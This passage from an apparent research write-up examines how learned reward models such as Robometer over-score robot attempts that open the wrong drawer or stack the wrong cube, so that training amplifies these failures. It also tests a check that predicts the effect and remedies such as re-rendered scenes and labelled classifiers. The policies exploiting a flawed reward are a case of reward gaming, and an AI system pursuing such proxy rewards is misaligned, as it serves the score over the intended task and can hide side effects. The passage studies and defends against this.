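An alternative to the rule is to check whether successes outscore wrong-object failures. Luo and colleagues compared the two on the five selector runs that used Robometer on the drawer task. A measure based on the rule had a correlation of .80 with the change in wrong-object failures, while the starting AUROC for successes against wrong-object failures had a correlation of .10. With only five runs, a correlation as strong as .80 arises by chance more than one time in ten. The better reason to prefer the rule is that the AUROC leaves out the other failures, and on the drawer task wrong-object failures mostly replace those other failures.

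Stronger evidence comes from 26 combinations of task, run and decoy colour, which also include LIV, an older model that measures how well an image matches a text. The team used the full formula and again set β from the measured gain in reward. Predicted and measured changes had a rank correlation of .89 for wrong-object failures and .79 for success. Of the 20 selector runs behind these results, 11 clearly increased wrong-object failures. Learned rewards don't always have this effect, so a test that can tell when they do is useful.

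The check also revealed a problem on real video. When Luo and colleagues scored the starting policy's 120 attempts on the physical robot, wrong-object failures averaged 0.59, successes 0.34 and all attempts 0.10. Only 10 attempts were wrong-object failures, but the gap between 0.59 and 0.10 is far too large to be chance. A rarer kind of failure would need many more attempts before its average was reliable.

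### Removing the reward for the wrong object

If the check gives a warning, training more gently doesn't solve the problem. Training the second drawer policy with Robometer raised success by 3.1 points and wrong-object failures by 2.0 points after 20 rounds, and by 8.4 and 3.8 points after 40. Stopping after 20 rounds would have limited the increase in wrong-object failures but given up more than half of the gain in success.

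Another method scores each attempt twice, once with the real instruction and once with an instruction naming the wrong drawer, and rewards the difference. This made the ranking worse, with an AUROC of 0.19 against wrong-object failures, because naming the upper drawer raised the scores of attempts that opened the middle one.

Luo and colleagues instead changed the images given to Robometer. After an attempt ends, the simulator restores its saved state for each of the eight frames, moves every object that the instruction doesn't name back to where it started, and redraws the frame. The arm and the named object stay where they were. In the redrawn frames of a wrong-object failure, the upper drawer never moves, so nothing seems to have happened. The average score for these failures drops from 0.61 to 0.19, while the average for successes hardly changes (0.64 to 0.61).

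With this re-rendered reward, success on the drawer task rose by 14.1 points and wrong-object failures rose by 1.9 points, almost the same as with true completion. In the stacking arrangement where Robometer had raised wrong-object stacks to 69%, the re-rendered reward reduced them to zero and raised success from 19% to 82%. On the physical robot, policies trained with the re-rendered reward made wrong-object failures in 10.8% of attempts, compared with 24.2% for the Robometer policies, and the two sets of policies succeeded about equally often.

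Redrawing the pictures without moving anything back didn't help, so the improvement came from the reset. A simpler rule, which cancels the reward if any unnamed object moves by more than 1 mm, failed. In 85 of the starting policy's 88 successes, the robot had nudged another drawer by more than 1 mm. Training under the rule cut successes from 88 to 25 in 512 attempts.

The method needs a simulator because it requires images of scenes that never happened. A real robot's camera can record the upper drawer open, but it can't also record the same moment with the drawer closed. Software could edit the image, but it would have to fill in what the open drawer hid, and any errors would affect the reward. A policy trained in simulation can still be moved to a real robot, as these were, but a robot learning from its own camera can't use the method.

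The re-rendered reward has limited value because a simulator that knows where every object is can often measure success directly. On the drawer task, it did no better than true completion. It would be most useful for tasks such as folding a shirt neatly, where a simulator can reset the objects but nobody can easily write a rule for success.

Re-rendering also removes evidence of side effects. If a robot knocks over a glass on its way to the drawer, and the instruction doesn't mention the glass, the re-rendered images show it still standing. Tian and colleagues count unsafe interactions among the behaviours that reward models already over-reward, and re-rendering would hide some of these interactions completely.

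For a real robot, labelled examples are a more practical remedy. Luo and colleagues trained a small classifier on 384 labelled drawer attempts, including some by policies that had learned from Robometer. It gave wrong-object failures an average score of 0.05, below the overall average of 0.12, so the check gave no reason to expect these failures to increase. Six training runs that started from the second drawer policy and used only the classifier raised success by 15.8 points and changed wrong-object failures by −1.2 points. Multiplying the classifier's output by Robometer's score gave nearly the same result, so Robometer added nothing measurable once the labels existed. The labels came from the simulator, but a person could produce them in about an hour at ten seconds per video. However, every new task needs its own classifier.

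### How widely the result applies

The experiments that retrain the whole policy cover two simulated tasks, with three to eight runs for most rewards. Both tasks make it easy to confuse the target with another object, because the upper drawer starts partly open in one and a decoy cube is almost the same colour as the target in the other. In an uncluttered scene with dissimilar objects, wrong-object failures may be too rare or score too low to matter. Nobody has measured how often ordinary robot tasks meet the conditions for amplification.

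No other team seems to have repeated the training experiments. Liang, Lin and colleagues discuss them in their November 2026 survey, and their benchmark tests a related question on recordings of real robots. It includes 34 failed attempts in which the robot made the right motion without the required effect, used the wrong object or destination, or broke another condition of the task. Robometer gave 9% of these failures a final score at least as high as that of the median success at the same task, and the larger version of VLAC did so for 72%.

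Robometer's 9% looks much better than its performance on the drawer task, where a wrong-object failure outscored a random success 46% of the time. But the two results measure different things, and the 34 attempts behind the 9% include some in which nothing useful happened, which should be easier to reject. With so few attempts, the true rate could be as high as about 24%. Still, the difference suggests that Robometer's weakness depends on the scene, and that a good result on one set of objects is weak evidence of how it will do on another.

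The benchmark also supports the explanation that these failures score well because they look like progress. General-purpose models such as GPT-6.1 Sol often lowered their progress estimates when a robot dropped something. But when a robot put an object in the wrong place, the models lowered their estimates hardly more often than at any other moment. Robometer responded to wrong placements more often than most models, but it still missed at least half of them.

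The check's main limit is that someone has to name the kind of failure in advance. Luo and colleagues knew to look for the wrong drawer. Their "other failures" could include another group that scores well, such as drawers that open to 50 mm, but the low average of that large category would hide it. A team can reduce this risk by sorting the starting policy's failures by score and watching the top 20 or so. If several failed in the same way, that kind of failure needs its own row in the table before training begins.
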